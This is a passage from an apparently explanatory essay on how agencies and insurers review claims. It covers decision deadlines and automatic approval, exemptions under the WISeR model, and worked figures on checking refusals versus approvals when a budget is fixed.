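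California addresses this by including "delay" in its ban and requiring insurers to make most decisions within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, of getting the information they need. A stronger rule would automatically approve a claim if nobody decided it in time. But if reviewers missed the deadline for 10% of the 3,100 files, the agency would pay about 28 valid claims and 282 invalid ones, more than doubling its wrongful approvals. Automatic approval therefore suits small or urgent payments better than large ones. The agency could instead pay something while people wait, but the Dutch allowance shows that this is dangerous when officials can later demand the money back. Claimants would have to be allowed to keep interim payments unless they had lied.

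WISeR exempts doctors whose requests usually succeed, to reduce delay. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives the threshold as a 90% approval rate over at least ten requests, while *WISeR Model* (2026), by Virtix Health, the company that reviews requests in Washington, gives 80%. Either threshold would be hard to reach in Texas, where early data showed that only 62% of requests were approved at first. Exemptions also help patients whose doctors have a long record more than patients whose doctors have just opened a practice.

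### When the money runs out

With a fixed budget, a wrongful approval can deprive an eligible person of a payment as well as cost taxpayers money. Suppose the agency in the example can pay only 5,000 people and draws lots among the claims it has approved. With no checks, about 4,870 of the payments go to people who qualify. The figure rises to 4,873 if the agency checks every refusal, 4,898 if it checks claims at random, and 4,910 if it uses all its checks on approvals. Checking every refusal adds only about three eligible recipients because most of the payments to people whose refusals were overturned would otherwise have gone to someone else who qualified.

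The differences are small, but they reverse the ranking. Checking refusals still has some value here because it gives a wrongly refused person the same chance in the lottery as everyone else, but it doesn't get much more help to people who qualify.

When housing, university places or kidneys are scarce, accepting one applicant means refusing another, so an agency would do better to compare applicants before it makes any final offers. Reviewers could concentrate on those just above and just below the cut-off, where a small error is most likely to change who is selected. They would need to check both groups equally carefully, because checking only the people below the cut-off could show who should move up but not who should move down to make room.
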